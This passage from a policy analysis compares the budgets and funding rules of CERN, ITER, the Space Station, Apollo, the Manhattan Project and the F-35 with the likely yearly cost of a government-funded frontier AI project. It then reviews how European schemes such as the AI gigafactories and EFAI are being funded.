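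Leaving ITER is much harder than leaving CERN, and the project's history helps explain why. At the end of the 1990s, when ITER was still a design, Congress stopped funding it and the United States pulled out. The other members carried on with a smaller reactor at about half the cost, and the United States rejoined in 2003. The 2006 treaty barred members from giving notice to withdraw for the first ten years, and Euratom, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction, and if it leaves once the reactor is running, it also owes its share of the dismantling costs. Leaving would therefore save a government mainly its share of operating costs, and operations have not started yet.

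These terms bind a state only as far as it chooses to honour them. The treaty provides for consultation, mediation and, if the parties agree, arbitration, but no court could make a government deliver a magnet it owes.

### The Space Station and payment by barter

The International Space Station has no common budget. Five agencies manage it: NASA, Russia's Roscosmos, and the European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies. Under an agreement their governments signed in 1998, each partner pays for its own modules and part of the shared costs. A partner's share of these costs equals the share of the station's research resources it has a right to use, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). Outside the Russian part of the station, NASA's share is 76.6%, Japan's 12.8%, Europe's 8.3% and Canada's 2.3%.

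The partners settle much of this by barter, which the 1998 agreement encourages. Europe, for example, needed the American Space Shuttle to launch its Columbus laboratory, and in return supplied two modules that connect other parts of the station. As with ITER, a government that barters spends its money on its own industry. The drawback is also the same, because nobody has to put a market price on either side of the exchange.

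Congress decides NASA's funding every year. In March 2024 it approved $2.88 billion for the station and its transport, about $283 million less than the President had requested, and NASA began looking for savings. The American contribution therefore has less legal protection than a CERN contribution, and the station agreement makes every partner's obligations subject to the availability of funds. In practice, NASA's spending on the station held steady at about $3 billion a year from 2013 to 2023, though inflation reduced its real value.

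Published figures for NASA's yearly spending on the International Space Station differ in what they cover. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021) used $3 billion, which covers operations, maintenance, research, and flights for crew and cargo. The 2024 audit gives $4.1 billion, or 16% of NASA's budget, because it adds nearly $1 billion for communications, training and other services that the station shares with other missions. Neither figure includes what the other partners spend.

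The totals need the same care. By 2022 NASA had spent about $118 billion, which consists of:

- $11 billion on Space Station Freedom, an American design that was never completed but evolved into the present station
- $74 billion on development, operations, research and Shuttle flights from 1994 to 2013
- $33 billion from 2014 to 2022, including the development of commercial spacecraft for crews

The sum adds dollars from different decades without adjusting for inflation, so it understates the cost in today's money. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* reports a lower total of $75 billion from an earlier audit, which also left out the partners' spending. The European Space Agency has estimated the cost to all partners at about €100 billion, including ten years of operation, with Europe paying about €8 billion. NASA alone has since spent more than that €100 billion.

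Each agency pays for its own cost increases, so a shared problem can go unfunded. The station is too large to fall to Earth safely without guidance, so NASA needs a spacecraft to steer it into an empty part of the Pacific. In 2024 Congress expressed support for this spacecraft but provided no money. NASA still signed a contract for $843 million that June, which does not cover the launch.

The 1998 space station agreement lets a partner leave on one year's notice, but none of the partners can easily run the station alone. Russian engines keep it at the right height and angle, and the plan for bringing it down also relies on them. As of September 2024, Russia had committed only until 2028, two years less than the others, and it commits four years at a time. The United States cannot replace Russia's contribution with cash at short notice, so Russia has far more influence than its share of the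 spending would suggest.

The United States has also tried to find customers to pay part of the station's costs. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in 2018 that the President had proposed ending direct federal funding for the station from 2025. In testimony reported by Business Insider, Paul Martin, then NASA's inspector general, described commercial interest over nearly 20 years as "scant" and thought private companies were unlikely to take on operating costs of $1.2 billion a year. The government still pays for the station, but NASA now plans to become a customer by renting space on privately owned stations, which it expects will save $1.3–1.8 billion a year.

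These plans may also be delayed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls the timetable for replacing the station "rather ambitious". It reports that NASA officials think the current station, which was designed to last 15 years, could last until the late 2030s if necessary.

### The three budgets side by side

The table's figures for the three projects are as comparable as the accounts allow. CERN's yearly figure covers the whole laboratory, while its total cost is for the LHC alone. ITER's yearly figure is an average, calculated by dividing the two estimates from 2018 by the 28 years between the treaty and the planned start of research. The Space Station's figures are for NASA only. The totals are not adjusted for inflation, and Swiss francs are converted at today's exchange rate.

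| | CERN | ITER | Space Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $1.7bn | Roughly $0.8–2.3bn | $4.1bn |
| Total cost | $4.3bn | $22–65bn | $118bn by 2022 |
| Number of payers | 25 members, 10 associates | 7 | 5 agencies |
| Largest payer's share | 20% (Germany) | 45% during construction (Euratom) | 77% of shared costs outside the Russian part (NASA) |
| Years from agreement to operation | 12 (1996–2008) | 28 (2006–2034, planned) | 2 (1998–2000), or 12 from the first agreement in 1988 |

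The more expensive the project, the more it depends on one payer. With only three cases this may be a coincidence, but it could also have a plausible explanation. A formula based on national income spreads the cost widely only if the largest economies are willing to pay their full share, and the United States wanted the Space Station far more than its partners did. The largest payer also tends to get more control than an equal vote would give it. The exception is CERN, where the largest payer, Germany, contributes only a fifth.

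Stable funding for these projects means roughly the same amount every year. CERN's contributions are adjusted for inflation, while NASA's spending on the station did not even keep up with it. Neither arrangement was designed for a programme whose costs double or triple in a year, as the leading AI companies' costs have. ITER did get large increases, but over decades and only because the alternative was to abandon a half-built reactor.

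Members find it hard to abandon a partly built collider or fusion reactor because it doesn't work until it is complete. A government that refuses the final payment wastes all its earlier ones, so it has a strong reason to pay even when the price has gone up. A computing cluster is much less protected against cuts. If the members of a joint AI project cancelled a third of next year's chips, the rest would still work and the project would train a smaller model, so finance ministries would be tempted to make that cut.

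Having no sales helps keep these budgets flat. A company with a successful product can show investors that a larger factory would earn more, but CERN can offer its members only more physics, with no reduction in what they pay. However, members keep contributing when the LHC shuts down for a long upgrade.

All three projects have also coped with shortages of money or parts by taking longer. Delay costs extra, because staff and buildings still have to be paid for, but the science keeps its value. The LHC, for example, started two years late and still found the Higgs boson. A joint AI project could delay in the same way only if it did not have to match the leading companies. A cluster sized to be competitive in one year would probably be too small if it arrived two years late.

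## How the sums compare, and what governments could afford

A year of frontier AI research would cost governments between three and a hundred times as much as a year of CERN, ITER or the Space Station. The range is wide because governments could choose any of three AI budgets and because estimates of ITER's cost differ. The table shows each yearly AI budget divided by each project's yearly spending.

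| Yearly spending | Low AI figure ($12bn) | Middle AI figure ($30bn) | High AI figure ($80bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN ($1.7bn) | 7 times | 18 times | 47 times |
| ITER ($0.8–2.3bn) | 5–15 times | 13–38 times | 35–100 times |
| Space Station, NASA only ($4.1bn) | 3 times | 7 times | 20 times |

The ratios for the Space Station are somewhat too high, because they leave out what NASA's partners spend. Still, $12 billion is about one and a half times the combined yearly spending of all three projects, even with the higher estimate for ITER. A laboratory with that budget would probably fall behind the leading companies.

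### Purchase prices and yearly bills

Such comparisons can mislead if they mix periods of different lengths. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* puts the €30–35 billion cost of an AI developer at a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. But the developer would spend its money over three years, while Horizon Europe's budget covers seven, so the developer's annual cost would be nearly 80% of the fund's annual budget. At the middle AI figure of $30 billion, the annual cost would be almost twice that budget.

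Capital costs are closer together than yearly costs. The Centre's planned cluster of 200,000 superchips would cost about $28 billion to set up, including buildings. That is six and a half times the cost of the Large Hadron Collider, one and a half times the estimate for CERN's proposed 90-kilometre collider, and 0.4 to 1.3 times the estimates for building ITER. The Space Station has no comparable figure because NASA's published totals combine construction and operating costs. A cluster of a million superchips would cost about $145 billion at the Centre's 2024 prices, more than the highest estimate for ITER. OpenAI's fleet would be roughly that size in late 2026 if it grew in line with the company's budget.

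The cluster would wear out much sooner than the collider. Spread over the years since the LHC started up in 2008, the collider's purchase price comes to about $240 million a year. Chips and network make up about $21 billion of the cluster's cost, and the Centre budgets for them to last three years, or $7 billion a year. The cluster therefore costs six and a half times as much as the collider to set up, but about thirty times as much per year of use. Governments used to paying for accelerators might overlook this if they compare only purchase prices.

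### What each member would owe

What governments can afford depends on their income. Whether they have ever paid such a sum together is a separate question, and here its answer is quite different.

Take two possible coalitions. The EU and the United Kingdom have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion. Adding the United States and Japan brings the total to about $60 trillion. (These are rounded figures for 2025 at market exchange rates. Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, which Belfield would also invite, would add around $7 trillion.)

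| Yearly AI figure | Share of GDP, EU and UK | Share of GDP, with the US and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| $12bn | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| $30bn | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| $80bn | 0.32% | 0.13% |

If every member paid the same share of its GDP, the bills would look like this:

| Member | $30bn project, EU and UK | $30bn project, with the US and Japan | $80bn project, EU and UK | $80bn project, with the US and Japan |
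|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | $15.3bn | – | $40.7bn |
| Germany | $6.0bn | $2.5bn | $15.9bn | $6.7bn |
| Japan | – | $2.2bn | – | $5.7bn |
| United Kingdom | $4.8bn | $2.0bn | $12.7bn | $5.3bn |
| France | $4.1bn | $1.7bn | $10.8bn | $4.5bn |
| Netherlands | $1.6bn | $0.7bn | $4.1bn | $1.7bn |

CERN's formula uses net national income instead of GDP, which would change the shares slightly. Ireland, for example, would owe less because much of its GDP is profit that belongs to foreign companies.

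Rich countries could afford these sums. A $30 billion project without the United States would cost $12 out of every $10,000 of European income. European governments spend roughly half of GDP, so the project would take up about a quarter of one percent of their budgets.

Earlier science projects set up by treaty cost far less. CERN costs its members about 0.006% of their GDP. Germany owes CERN about $315 million for 2026. Its $6.0 billion share of the European AI project would be 19 times as large, and its $2.5 billion share of the wider project would be 8 times as large.

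### When a growing bill reaches a ceiling

So far the sums are for a single year. A project that has to match the leading companies faces a rising bill, and there must be some share of GDP above which its members would refuse to pay. If the yearly cost starts at C<sub>0</sub> and grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a ceiling K after

*t* = ln(K / C<sub>0</sub>) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the $60 trillion coalition will pay at most 0.5% of its GDP, which is $300 billion a year. If costs start at $50 billion, between the middle and high AI figures, they can grow sixfold before they hit the ceiling. With costs doubling every year, that takes ln(6) / ln(2), or about 2.6 years. The table repeats the calculation for lower ceilings and other rates of growth.

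| Ceiling | Costs triple yearly | Costs double yearly | Costs grow 50% a year | Costs grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of GDP ($300bn) | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 9.8 years |
| 0.25% of GDP ($150bn) | 1.0 years | 1.6 years | 2.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.1% of GDP ($60bn) | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 1.0 years |

How fast costs grow matters much more than how generous the members are. If costs double every year, persuading every parliament to raise the ceiling from 0.5% to 1% of GDP gives the project one more year. Economic growth doesn't help much at that rate either. If the coalition's GDP grows by 4% a year and the ceiling rises with it, the 2.6 years become 2.7. If costs grow by 20% a year, though, the same 4% extends 9.8 years to about 12.5, so a project whose costs grow slowly could stay affordable for a long time.

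Doubling is slower than the recent growth in compute spending, which was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. The cost of the largest computing site also seems to have more than doubled each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Chips also do more work per dollar each year, by a factor of about 1.3 in the calculations of Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Dividing 3.3 by 1.3 suggests that the cost of the largest site has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

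Growth in costs may slow before governments reach their limit, because the companies' money is limited too. Epoch AI expected in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to build faster. If their spending growth slowed to 20% a year, a joint project could keep up with them for about a decade under the 0.5% ceiling. The case for state funding at the frontier therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much private investors will put in.

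### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The United States spent a far larger share of its income on the Manhattan Project, and again on Apollo, than CERN's members spend on CERN. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo put astronauts on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two programmes' costs in 2008 dollars.

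| | Duration | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Share of US GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 5 fiscal years | $22bn | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | 14 fiscal years | $98bn | 0.4% | 2.2% |

At the same 0.4% of GDP, the EU and the United Kingdom would pay $100 billion a year, and the coalition that also includes the United States and Japan would pay $240 billion. All three AI figures are below both amounts, although $80 billion is quite close to what Europe alone would pay.

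The comparison looks very different in inflation-adjusted dollars. Adjusted for inflation of roughly 50% since 2008, the entire Manhattan Project cost about $33 billion, hardly more than one year at the middle AI figure. Apollo cost about $150 billion over 14 years, which is less than two years at the high figure. The GDP and dollar comparisons are both correct. Share of GDP measures the burden on the country that paid for a programme, and the economy was much smaller then. Inflation-adjusted dollars show roughly how much a programme could buy, and on that measure frontier AI is already larger than either project.

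Spending on both programmes rose quickly to a peak and then fell quickly, because each had a goal it could reach. The Manhattan Project also ran far over budget. Its planners had estimated $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. Such a large overrun was easier to hide in wartime, when the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking about the project.

A third case in the same comparison is federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Spending peaked at 0.1% of GDP in 1980, close to the 0.12% a European coalition would pay for the middle AI figure. This is a peacetime, mostly civilian precedent for spending on this scale, but a single government provided the money, and funding fell steadily for most of the 1980s as oil became cheaper.

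### The F-35 and its paying partners

The F-35 fighter is a better test of joint funding, because allied governments have helped pay for it for more than two decades. Belfield puts its "initial R&D cost" at $400 billion and compares that with the cost of building and operating a cluster for a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. The $400 billion figure is far too high for research and development. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives the following estimates, in billions of dollars.

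| | 2001 | 2012 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.4 | 55.2 | 87.4 |
| Procurement | 196.6 | 335.7 | 393.8 |
| Military construction | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Total acquisition | 233.0 | 395.7 | 485.2 |

Belfield's $400 billion is close to the 2012 estimate for the whole F-35 acquisition and to the later estimate for buying the aircraft. Development alone cost less than a quarter of that sum when he wrote. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's estimate for total acquisition has reached $536 billion, and that development accounts for about $19 billion of the increase. That puts development at about $106 billion.

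Part of Belfield's comparison holds once the label is corrected, since a cluster is also a purchase. But the Pentagon spreads the cost of the F-35, the most expensive weapons programme in the world, over decades. The $536 billion covers spending through 2049, as American Machinist notes, so it averages about $11 billion a year from 2001. Similarly, Congress provided $11.1 billion to buy 98 aircraft in the 2020 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020), which was about 0.05% of US GDP. Even the $1.93 trillion lifetime cost, which includes fuel, staff and upgrades into the 2080s, averages only about $24 billion a year, less than the middle AI figure.

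GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) reports that eight partner countries pledged $4.5 billion to the F-35's development, or 13.7% of the cost of the phase then under way, and the United States covered the rest. The shares had little to do with national income. Britain pledged $2.1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million, while Canada, with a larger economy than the Netherlands, pledged $100 million. Countries chose among three levels of partnership, and most cared above all about contracts for their own firms. The Pentagon suggested that those firms could earn $5 to $40 for every dollar their governments contributed. Most partners could leave the development phase if the contracts disappointed them.

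The partners could share later cost increases but did not have to, and GAO warned that the United States might pay for almost all of them. If all eight partners had kept to their original pledges while development costs grew to $87.4 billion, their share would have fallen to about 5%.

An AI project with the F-35's split would cost the United States much more than one in which each country paid the same share of its GDP. The United States would pay $26 billion of a $30 billion budget instead of $15 billion. It would pay $69 billion of an $80 billion budget, or 0.23% of its GDP, and would probably have to absorb most of the growth as well.

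### What spending on Apollo's scale would buy

Berg and Ho estimate what the United States could train if it spent 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, on AI. They say NASA received that share of GDP at the height of Apollo, which may be too high. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966 and two thirds of it went to Apollo, so if Apollo took 0.4% of GDP, all of NASA took about 0.6%.

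Berg and Ho assume that the government pays $244 billion a year for three years and spends 80% of it on chips that improve by a factor of 1.3 each year. The project uses every chip for a single 100-day run at 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, which gives about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. A second method, which adds up the chips that American companies would buy on current trends, gives 27 million H100 equivalents and about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they put the cost of the power plants at only about $8 billion.

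Since the first method scales with money, it also shows what smaller budgets would buy.

| Yearly spending for three years | Largest 100-day run | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| $12bn | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 280 |
| $30bn | 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | About 700 |
| $80bn | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | About 1,800 |
| $244bn | 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | About 5,600 |

All of these are upper limits. A real project would need many of its chips for experiments during those 100 days, and Berg and Ho acknowledge that money cannot easily shorten test runs. They also leave out the effect of such a large buyer on chip prices. This omission is serious because, by their own figures, $244 billion a year is about what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. A government project of that size would have to take over much of the companies' supply or outbid them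 for it. Merging the companies' existing clusters would save some of the money, and Berg and Ho think this alone could bring the largest training runs forward by about a year.

### Which budgets have a precedent

Even the low AI figure is more than governments have spent in a year on CERN, ITER or the Space Station, all shared scientific projects. Governments have spent more on defence. A European coalition paying $12 billion a year would spend about the same share of GDP as the United States spent on F-35s in 2020. If the United States and Japan joined, the same share would pay for the $30 billion-a-year project. Europe alone would have to spend roughly 0.1% of its GDP on that project, the share that American energy research reached in 1980. Of these programmes, only Apollo and the Manhattan Project, in their peak years, fell between that level and 0.4% of GDP.

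The high figure of $80 billion, projected for late 2027, would be within the limit of 0.4% of GDP for both coalitions at that time. If costs then doubled every year, Europe alone would exceed the limit within four months. The wider coalition would exceed it in mid-2029, or in late 2028 if costs tripled every year. From then on, the project would cost its members a larger share of GDP than Apollo did in its most expensive year, and it would have no endpoint like the Moon landing after which spending could fall.

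## Whether governments would keep paying

Rich countries can afford a frontier AI project, at least until its costs have multiplied several times. But each would be better off if the others paid. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), by the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser, used this incentive to try to explain why the United States carried so much of the cost of defending NATO.

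### Why members of an alliance underpay

Olson and Zeckhauser treated defence as a public good. If American missiles deter an attack on Europe, they protect Belgium whether or not Belgium has paid, and protecting Belgium doesn't reduce Denmark's protection. Each ally weighs the full cost of its spending against only its share of the benefit, so it spends too little. The largest ally has the most to protect, so it keeps buying defence after the smaller allies already have as much as they would have paid for themselves.

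A joint AI project has the same problem if all members can use the model no matter how much they pay. Suppose a project has two member states, Large and Small, and Large's economy is three times the size of Small's. Suppose also that when the project spends *G* billion dollars a year, one more billion is worth 30/*G* billion to Large and 10/*G* billion to Small, so each extra billion is worth less than the one before.

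- On its own, Large would stop at $30 billion, where another billion is worth exactly a billion to it. Small would stop at $10 billion.
- In a joint project, Large's $30 billion is already more than Small wants. Another billion is worth only $0.33 billion to Small, so Small pays nothing.
- For the two together, another billion is worth 40/*G*, so the best total is $40 billion.

The project ends up a quarter too small, and Large pays for all of it despite having only three quarters of the income. If Large promised $30 billion and Small promised $10 billion, the agreement would not hold on its own, because Small would lose only about $250 million in benefits for every $1 billion it withheld.

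Underfunding gets worse without a dominant member. If Large split into three states the size of Small, the four states would together spend $10 billion instead of $40 billion. A European project without the United States would be closer to this case, since even Germany has only about a fifth of the combined GDP of the EU and the United Kingdom.

Binding shares solve the problem in theory. If every extra billion costs Small $250 million and Large $750 million, both want a budget of exactly $40 billion. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended splitting additional costs by fixed percentages for this reason, and CERN's assessed contributions work similarly. But the members still have to agree to the percentages and stay in the project.

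The 1966 account fitted NATO well at the time, when larger members spent a larger share of their income on defence. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the pattern had weakened since the late 1960s. They attributed this to NATO's growing reliance on conventional forces, which mostly protect the country that pays for them and so gave allies more reason to buy their own.

### Withholding the model from states that do not pay

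A joint project can withhold its model from non-members much more easily than an alliance can withhold deterrence. It can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests only from members. Small then has to choose between paying its $10 billion share and doing without the $40 billion model.

How much Small would pay depends on its alternative. In the example, replacing a model that cost G<sub>1</sub> with one that cost G<sub>2</sub> is worth 10 × ln(G<sub>2</sub>/G<sub>1</sub>) billion dollars a year to Small. If its only alternative is to build its own model for $10 billion, joining brings $13.9 billion in extra benefits and saves the $10 billion, so Small would pay up to $23.9 billion. If it can instead spend $2 billion on access to a commercial model as good as a $30 billion one, joining is worth only $4.9 billion, less than half of its share.

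Excluding governments that don't pay therefore raises money only if the joint model is clearly better than what outsiders can buy, or if members trust it more. If the project fell behind AI companies, it would lose this leverage over its members just when it needed more money from them.

The threat to exclude a state also has to be believable. Once the model exists, the only cost of serving another state is inference, so the members gain by admitting a latecomer at almost any fee. Non-members would benefit anyway from published safety research and from any accidents the project prevented. And if the project publishes its weights, as supporters of open science would like, it can no longer withhold the model from them.

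A state that pays mainly to keep its access is much like a subscriber. Its payment is still legally a contribution, but the project would have to be useful to the state to receive it.

### Budgets that last one year or seven

Governments could not easily time their payments to match the costs of AI even if they all wanted to. The US Congress appropriates money every year and the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, while AI chips stay useful for about four years.

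A yearly budget can grow as costs rise, but the project cannot rely on that. When Congress is late in passing a budget, it usually extends the previous year's spending for a few weeks or months. If the project's budget was due to double from $30 billion to $60 billion and Congress was three months late, the project would receive $7.5 billion for those months instead of $15 billion. US law also generally bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not yet appropriated. That makes long contracts for compute harder to sign, and short ones are expensive, as Anthropic has found.

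A seven-year budget is dependable but hard to increase. The Commission proposed the EU budget for 2028–2034 in July 2025, so it had to guess the needs of 2034 nine years ahead. The table shows what happens to a flat budget that covers the whole cost in its first year.

| Growth in costs | Cost in year 7 (year 1 = 1) | Part of the seven-year bill that the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 3 | 54% |
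| 50% a year | 11 | 22% |
| Doubling every year | 64 | 6% |

The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* says that the cost of developing frontier models multiplies by 3.5 each year, which would make it about 12 times higher after two years. A cluster that the project bought in 2028 would also need replacing around 2032, so the same EU budget would have to pay for two clusters, and nobody can say in advance how large the second should be.

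The EU cannot easily add money halfway through a project. Warso (2026) explains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that the Commission can only move and repackage funds within programmes the EU has already approved. In 2018 the Commission set a target of at least €1 billion a year for AI, and in April 2026 it presented €1 billion of funding calls as an achievement.

### Contracts for home industry

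Governments pay more willingly when the money goes to their own firms, as with ITER and the F-35. The European Space Agency's rules require it to award contracts to each country's industry roughly in proportion to what that country pays.

An AI project would struggle to offer European governments the same bargain. Chips and the network connecting them make up about 59% of the Centre's 2024 budget, and most of that money would go to American designers and their Asian manufacturers. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, relaying Politico, reports that a senior Commission official admitted American suppliers such as Nvidia are everywhere, but hoped others could contribute to later upgrades. The United States would have more reason to pay, since much of its allies' money, as well as its own, would go to American companies.

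A European member can get a site, with the construction work and perhaps preferred access, but dividing a project this way tends to scatter the chips. The Czech Republic's new "AI factory", a supercomputer with support staff, will cost about €40 million, half from the EU and half from national funds. According to Centrum.cz's *Ostrava bude mít další superpočítač. Pomůže testovat pokročilé modely AI*, it will have around 300 chips, and half of its capacity will be for Czech users. That arrangement is sensible for a university or a small company, but a frontier training run works best with a very large number of chips close together.

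Industry groups press for the same thing. The European AI Forum has asked the Commission in a letter to ensure that public money for large AI data centres builds up European firms and that the sites primarily serve European start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions. Accepting such conditions would help a project get funding, but would make it harder to put all of its compute into one model.

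### What governments have agreed to pay so far

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. She called it a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). According to Warso, international investors pledged €150 billion of this over five years, and the other €50 billion would come from the Commission, drawn from existing programmes and probably from member states. The investors attached conditions, and Warso asks whether much of their money would have gone to European AI anyway.

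The part of InvestAI that most resembles a joint project is a set of "gigafactories", very large computing sites that companies would build with public help. Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025) describes the original plan as a €20 billion fund for four sites with around 100,000 chips each. AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the Commission opened the tender in July 2026, offering up to €10 billion of public money for seven sites and hoping to attract €20 billion from private investors. If the original fund was to be entirely public, the public money per site has fallen from €5 billion to €1.4 billion.

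Little of the €10 billion is certain. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the maximum the EU will pay for each project, and participating states have to match it.

| | Sites | EU money per site, phase one | EU money per site, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller projects | 4 | €100m | €400m |
| Larger projects | 3 | €200m | €800m |
| All projects together | 7 | €1bn | €4bn |

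The EU has allocated the €1 billion for phase one. The €4 billion for phase two depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. With matching national funds, €2 billion is reasonably firm and €8 billion is uncertain.

Reports differ on the size of the sites. AP gives at least 100,000 chips each, while Antena 3 gives 25,000 to 75,000 for the smaller sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the larger ones. The low end of each range is probably for phase one, because phase two is supposed to multiply capacity by 2.5 to 3. In that case the seven sites would start with 220,000 chips in total. The Centre's plan for 2026 had 400,000 in one project.

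Private investors may also hold back. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays interviews with three unnamed participants in the application process, who say that few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The public share, about a third, covers only the chips, so investors would have to pay for the buildings, staff and electricity. Bidders have reason to complain about terms they hope to improve, and a Commission official told journalists that demand already fills the existing sites. But the Berlin think tank interface also argues that the gigafactories will fail to train frontier models unless their planners secure enough demand from the start.

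Loans have played almost no part yet. The European Investment Bank has agreed only to advise the consortia that want to build gigafactories, though Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development* describes this as "paving the way for potential EIB co-financing".

Governments have paid considerably more cash for shared supercomputers. The EU and European states buy these together through a body called EuroHPC, and the machines serve many sciences besides AI. EuroHPC and a French-led consortium are paying €554 million for one of the largest, Alice Recoque in France, according to insideHPC's *AMD and Eviden to Build €554 France-Based Exascale Supercomputer* (2025). The Commission puts European and national spending on EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027, or about €1.4 billion a year, which is close to what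 CERN spends.

EuroHPC lends developers computing time on a network shared by many users. In June 2026 a consortium called EUROPA won up to 2.5% of the network's total capacity for a year to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. According to a description cited in AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*, this is the largest allocation ever offered to a European AI project.

Other schemes are smaller. The Commission launched RAISE in November 2025 to pool resources for scientists who work on or with AI. It began with a pilot of €107 million, about 1% of the yearly cost of the Centre's plan. Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI* reports that Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is offering €125 million in a competition to create three European frontier laboratories. Germany alone is funding the competition, and the winners would be companies.

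Current AI, a foundation that supports open datasets and tools, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with about $400 million in pledges. Euronews (2025) reports that eleven governments support it. But The Innovator lists the French government alongside charitable foundations, Google and Salesforce, and says only that eight other countries gave their "backing", which may not include money.

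### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven EU states launched on 2 December 2026, is the closest thing so far to a laboratory where several governments develop AI together. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment. Governments would mainly lend EFAI computing capacity while companies supply the investment, whereas governments fund CERN in cash.

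The states are preparing a consortium to hold the computing capacity, using an EU legal form for multi-country digital projects. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. According to Libnanews, each country still has to join through its national procedures, and other states may join too. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and first lines of research.

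The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls this "initial funding", although the private partners' €800 million is partly computing time and engineering help. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole sum to two companies, the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's German owner. Part of AMD's contribution may be discounted or donated AI hardware, whose value is easy to overstate.

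The governments' part is less definite. They are studying whether to give EFAI the 100 million processor hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year. That would be generous by the standards of European research. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build open language models for Europe, received 1.5 million hours for a year on a Finnish supercomputer (about 170 chips), and EFAI would get 67 times as much each year.

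EFAI would have about 3% as many chips as the Centre in the 2024 proposal, whose 200,000 superchips contain 400,000 chips. If EFAI's chips were H100s, it would have only about 1% of the Centre's computing power, because the Centre's cluster is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. If EFAI used a full year's chip-hours on one training run, H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would provide about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, seven times the compute used to train GPT-4. This assumes that all the hours are on one machine, but the governments have not said which sites will supply them or how many hours each country will give.

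If the €1 billion covers five years, EFAI has about €200 million a year, which is 2% of the yearly cost of the Centre's plan. Anthropic spent €200 million on compute about every two days in the third quarter of 2026. EFAI does not need to match that spending, because it does not plan to compete with commercial chatbots.

EFAI seems to have grown out of the "Frontier AI Initiative", an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, although the announcement may not present it that way. The Centre wrote that the earlier project would be the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and would start in the first quarter of 2026. It was meant to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over", so its founders did not intend to fund a growing frontier developer indefinitely. EFAI now expects to begin work and announce further contributors in the second quarter of 2027.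 If it is the same project, its start has been delayed by more than a year.

The table shows government and company offers to these schemes separately. Adding the columns would not give a meaningful total, because the periods differ and some of the offers are conditional.

| | Public cash | Public computing time | Loans | Private contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | €2bn fairly firm if states match the EU, up to €8bn more uncertain | – | Possible, none agreed | €20bn sought |
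| EuroHPC, 2021–2027 | €10bn | Up to 2.5% of capacity for EUROPA, for one year | – | – |
| RAISE pilot | €107m | – | – | – |
| Current AI | Part of $400m | – | – | Part of $400m |
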